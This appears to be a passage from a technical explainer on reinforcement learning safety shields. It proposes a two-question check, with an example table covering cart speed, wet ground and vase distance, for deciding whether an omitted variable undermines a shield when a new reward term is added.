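A designer could ask two questions about each omitted variable before adding a term to the reward. This check is a proposal, not an established method.

1. In the same abstract state and with the same action, does the agent's expected return depend on the variable?
2. If so, does the variable also help predict the next abstract state or a harm?

The first question covers future reward as well as immediate reward, so the cart's speed counts if the reward is for early arrival.

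| Omitted variable and reward | Affects return? | Predicts movement or harm? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parcel colour, with higher fees for red | Yes | No | Leave it out |
| Cart's speed, with a reward for early arrival | Yes | Yes, movement | Add speed or cap it |
| Wet ground, with a bonus for rain | Yes | Yes, movement | Add a sensor or use worst-case probabilities |
| Distance from the vase, with a reward for fast delivery | Yes | Yes, harm | Add a label |

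To answer the second question, testers group their records by abstract state and action, then compare what happened at different values of the variable. They may have to vary it deliberately, because the records contain no evidence about wet bends if the old policy never took the bend on wet ground.

Two positive answers are a reason to examine the abstraction more closely, but it may still be sound. For example, if a fuller water tank earns more reward, both answers are positive for the fraction of a litre that the abstraction omits, but the shield is safe as long as its model meets the covering condition.

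The variable can matter even if it is only correlated with something that affects the movement. If red parcels are usually heavier, an agent that prefers them will fly heavy loads more often, so the designer should treat the colour fee as a risk until the abstract model accounts for weight.
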